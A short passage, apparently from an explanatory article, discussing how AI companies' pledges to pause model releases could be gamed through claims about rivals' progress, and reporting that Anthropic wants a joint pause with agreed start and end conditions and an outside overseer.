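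The opposite presumption would require a company to pause unless it had clear evidence that a rival was about to release a comparable model. It would cause more pointless pauses and give companies a reason to spy on each other. If several companies made such pledges, each might cite the others' progress as an excuse, and all of them could release models they would have preferred to hold back jointly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wants a joint pause to have agreed conditions for starting and ending, and someone to oversee it. An outside body that could inspect every participant would make it harder for a company to make up a threat from a rival.
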